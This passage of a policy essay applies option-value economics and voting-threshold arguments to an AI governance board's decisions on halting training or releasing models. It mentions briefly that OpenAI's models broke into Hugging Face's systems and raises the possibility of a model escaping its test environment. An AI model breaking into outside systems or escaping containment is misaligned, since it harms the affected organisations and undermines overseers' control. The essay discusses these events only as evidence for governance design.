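Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made that argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) with a tract of land that a planner can develop now, develop later or preserve. The planner doesn't know what the land will be worth in its natural state but will find out before the later decision. Developing now can't be undone, while preserving the land now leaves both choices open. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of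 developing and preserving will therefore undervalue preservation, because that comparison leaves out the chance to decide later with better information.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose that deploying it now is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8, so it is worth +1 on average. Waiting loses 2 but reveals which outcome would occur. The board can then deploy if it would gain 10 and otherwise not deploy, which gains nothing. That averages 5, or +3 after subtracting the 2 lost by waiting, so the board should wait even though deploying now is better than never deploying.

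In general, the value of being able to decide later is

E[max(deploy, don't deploy)] − max(E[deploy], E[don't deploy])

where E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of making the best choice in each case, and the second is the result of making the single choice that is best on average. The difference can never be negative. Here it is 5 − 1 = 4, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.

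The value of waiting depends on what the board learns. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble later, worth +1, but the delay subtracts 2, for a total of −1. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What the board assumes | Deploy now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals whether the model is good or bad | +1 | +3 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | +1 | −1 |
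| Waiting allows a test that is right four times in five | +1 | +1.2 |
| The board can withdraw a bad model, which cuts the loss from 8 to 2 | +4 | +3 |
| Waiting carries a one-in-three chance that a rival releases a similar model first | +1 | 0 |

A fairly good test barely justifies the delay, and one that was right three times in four would not justify it. Being able to withdraw the model matters just as much. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that real cases have many degrees of irreversibility, as when a secondary forest replaces a felled one but has different ecological features. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger before releasing weights than before opening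 a service to customers, and a board could sensibly use different rules for the two.

The value of waiting can also be small compared with everything else in dispute. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more. Members of an AI board might likewise agree about irreversibility but disagree about whether deploying a model would bring a gain of 10 or 100.

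### Does a pause teach anything?

Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, which keeps a technology at the same scale and delays its benefits, from learning by doing, which means developing and using it further at the risk of an irreversible mistake. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in makes the earlier lack of harm less reassuring, but it supports their point about learning, since OpenAI discovered the weakness by running the models.

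How much people learn from a pause also depends on what they do during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using the current one. A pause removes the first while it lasts, but the second continues. Safety research can make both current and later models less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the danger. If the same developer uses the pause to serve more customers, it learns much less and still faces the danger from its current model.

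Gan's numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If a month provides much less than the group assumes, the same reduction in danger could take years. A member who votes to wait should therefore be able to say what the board will find out and roughly when.

### When a pause is hard to undo

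The argument can also support deploying now. Suppose a rival might release a similar model while the board waits. In the table's last row, the rival then takes the whole gain if the model is good, while the board's members still suffer the whole loss if it is bad. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of a rival release exceeds 22 percent. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change, where waiting avoids spending that may be unrecoverable but may allow irreversible warming.

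*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates that a rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The rival initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that help shrinks as the gap closes. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The catch-up time also falls as computing power grows, so after a two-year pause the weaker rival could catch up in under six months. In this scenario, the leader would seldom lose its lead through a month's delay, but it might through a long pause that its rival didn't join.

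*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can still serve a country's own interest if the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence would outweigh what the country could expect to gain from being ahead. That reply is more convincing for a moratorium that both countries keep, and it doesn't help a board whose members halt while a capable outsider continues.

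People may also die while the board waits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a superintelligence might save by curing disease and ageing. If people alive today have 40 more years on average, and success would give them 1,400, then launching at once increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. This cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave them only 60 years, the cut-off would be about 33 percent.

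Those figures compare launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom includes safety research, a short wait is often best, though slow progress can favour launching sooner because waiting then adds little safety. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. So even this argument for speed supports careful checks between training and deployment, but it does not support a low threshold for stopping training.

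A board will also decide about many models that would save few of those 170,000 people. The daily deaths count against a delay only to the extent that it postpones cures, and new treatments would still need clinical trials. But the deaths that a delay does cause are as irreversible as anything a bad release could do. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The two decisions differ because the board can usually still choose whether to release a model after a month's halt, but cannot reverse the release of its weights.

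That holds only if the halt ends. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium hardening into a permanent ban, and chips and algorithms continuing to improve during the pause so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting to impose a halt also has a lasting downside, because AI chips keep spreading and become harder to track.

### From waiting to an unequal threshold

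None of this justifies giving three members the power to halt. If all nine members accepted the numbers in the example, all nine would vote to wait, so a simple majority rule would suffice. If they disagreed about the danger, or about what waiting would reveal, each could vote on their own estimates. Irreversibility is a reason to vote for delay, but a defender who wants those votes to count for more has to explain why a majority would tend to undervalue delay.

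One reason is that the board may vote on the same model repeatedly, and if a release is final, its supporters have to win only once. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of the nine members has a 30 percent chance of misjudging it and voting to deploy. Under simple majority rule, the board would wrongly approve deployment in about 10 percent of votes. If it votes every month and each member's errors are independent, the chance that it releases the model within a year is 71 percent. If deployment requires seven of the nine votes, the chance falls to 5 percent. A mistaken halt is less serious here, because the board can correct it the following month.

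Errors would not be independent from one vote to the next. A member who trusts a flawed test in January will probably still trust it in February, so repeated votes would add less danger than they would if errors were independent. The board could also reduce the problem without changing the threshold by refusing to vote again on the same model without new evidence. Still, the danger of repeated votes is a reason why an irreversible outcome might need more votes, and it holds even if the cautious members are no wiser than the others.

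Short-term gains might also tempt a majority to undervalue waiting. Goodin and List mention that some economists recommend supermajority rules for central bankers, to keep them to long-term goals despite such temptations. Releasing a model could likewise bring profits quickly and harm later. But officials might also be tempted to halt too readily, because the public could blame them for a disaster but never learn about a treatment that arrived two years late.

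McGinnis and Rappaport argue that constitutional provisions should be hard to pass because they are hard to repeal. This argument applies well to releasing a model's weights, which no vote can reverse. By the same reasoning, a halt that takes seven votes to lift should need broad support to impose, but a rule of seven votes to deploy and three to halt lets three members impose one.

### People without a vote

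A majority might also undervalue waiting because much of the danger from deployment falls on people outside the board. Nine governments could share the profits from a model while a country with no seat suffered the cyberattacks. But outsiders also lose when the board wrongly holds back a useful model. Suppose a wrong release does 8 units of harm to the members and 24 to everyone else, while a wrong halt does 10 to the members and 30 to everyone else. Counting the outsiders multiplies both harms by four, so the best threshold does not change. Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for a higher deployment threshold only if they bear a larger share of the harm from a wrong release than from a wrong halt.

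Outsiders also differ among themselves. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. His argument is about people's interests, which may not match their opinions. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

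People who aren't born yet may have the clearest reason to want extra caution. If AI killed everyone, they would never live, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately considers only people alive today. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper compares this to advising someone who doesn't want to die but is indifferent to killing others. The interests of future people seem to justify a higher threshold for deploying a system that might cause extinction. They give much less support to a high threshold for models whose worst effects would be serious but limited, and none to a permanent ban, which would deny future people the benefits as well.

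Even if outsiders deserve extra weight, it doesn't follow that any three governments should exercise it for them. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead propose giving affected communities a veto over transferring or deploying AI research for military use. Communities could use it only in response to set triggers, such as surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, and others could appeal. This would give the power to the people it is meant to protect. However, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the body holding the veto. A veto over deployment also can't help people harmed by delay.

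### Four tests and a thirty-day halt

Members who want a low threshold for pausing will find reasons for one, so it helps to have a way to tell whether those reasons justify the threshold or only reflect the members' preference.

A good reason for making deployment harder than pausing should make sense without naming the preferred outcome. "Halting is safer" doesn't meet this standard because it names halting. The principle that an outcome nobody can undo should need more votes does meet it, since someone who wanted to deploy could accept that principle before knowing which model was under discussion.

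A reason for making deployment harder than halting should support the opposite rule if the facts were reversed. If a halt would break up a research team for good, while the company could withdraw the model within minutes, someone who cared about irreversibility would want the halt to need more votes. Anyone who still wanted three votes to be enough for a halt would be relying on some other reason.

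A reason for making deployment harder than pausing should support the size of the gap between the two thresholds as well as its direction, as Goodin and List ask. The formula for unequal stakes can do this if the members agree on the ratio of the stakes.

Finally, the advantage should be able to lapse when the reason for it no longer holds. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* meets this standard less well. The campaign group wants an indefinite pause that ends when there is broad consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely. PauseAI deserves credit for stating a condition in advance, which it does partly to prevent AI from becoming permanently taboo. But requiring broad consensus lets a minority prolong the pause by continuing to disagree.

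Under one compromise, any three of the nine members could halt a training run or release for thirty days, after which a simple majority would decide. This resembles the thirty-day emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty, except that three members would hold the power instead of one official. The reason for the rule is easy to state neutrally. A substantial minority may delay a decision that is hard to reverse while the board looks for evidence.

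The power would have to cover more than halts to pass the test of reversed facts. A board might order a developer to delete a model's weights or dismantle a data centre, and these orders are also hard to undo. If three members could suspend these orders for thirty days too, members who wanted to deploy would have the same protection.

The earlier example supports letting three members insist on a thirty-day halt. If the model is good, the halt loses 2. If it is bad, the halt reduces the loss from 8 to 2, a saving of 6. Wrongly omitting a halt therefore does three times as much harm as halting unnecessarily, so the stakes formula requires seven votes to go ahead at once, which three members can block. The same numbers don't support letting three members impose a permanent halt, because stopping for good would sacrifice a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 8, and at those stakes no threshold does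 better than simple majority. The figures are invented, and the formula treats votes as expressing what members themselves have at stake, but the example shows that a gap between thresholds that is justified for a delay can be far too large for a final decision.

A thirty-day halt would have to be long enough to learn something. At the rate in Gan's scenario, a month of safety research with all of a developer's computing power would reduce the danger by only about a fifth. A halt this short is better suited to answering a specific question, such as whether a model escaped from its test environment or whether a surprising result holds up when outsiders repeat the test. Neither of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted longer than two weeks. If the question needed a year of research, the three members would have to persuade two others to extend the halt.

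The automatic lapse limits the delay only if the charter prevents the same members from renewing the halt. Otherwise three members could halt a model every month, and the compromise would have the same effect as the rule of seven and three. If each member could join only one halt of a given model, nine members could form three groups of three and delay it for at most ninety days without majority support. That is a quarter of the time that Gan's weaker rival needs to catch up, but about two thirds of the time that a rival with equal computing power needs, so a board in a close race might allow only one halt per model. The charter should also let the activity resume if no vote takes place by the thirtieth day, or the three could prolong the halt by keeping the question off the agenda. It could also require the board to renew the power to halt every few years by simple majority.

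The compromise works least well for releasing weights. After the thirty days, five members can approve a release that no later majority can reverse, and if the vote fails, they can try again. The board could reasonably require six or seven votes only for releasing weights, while letting five members open a service that they could later shut down.
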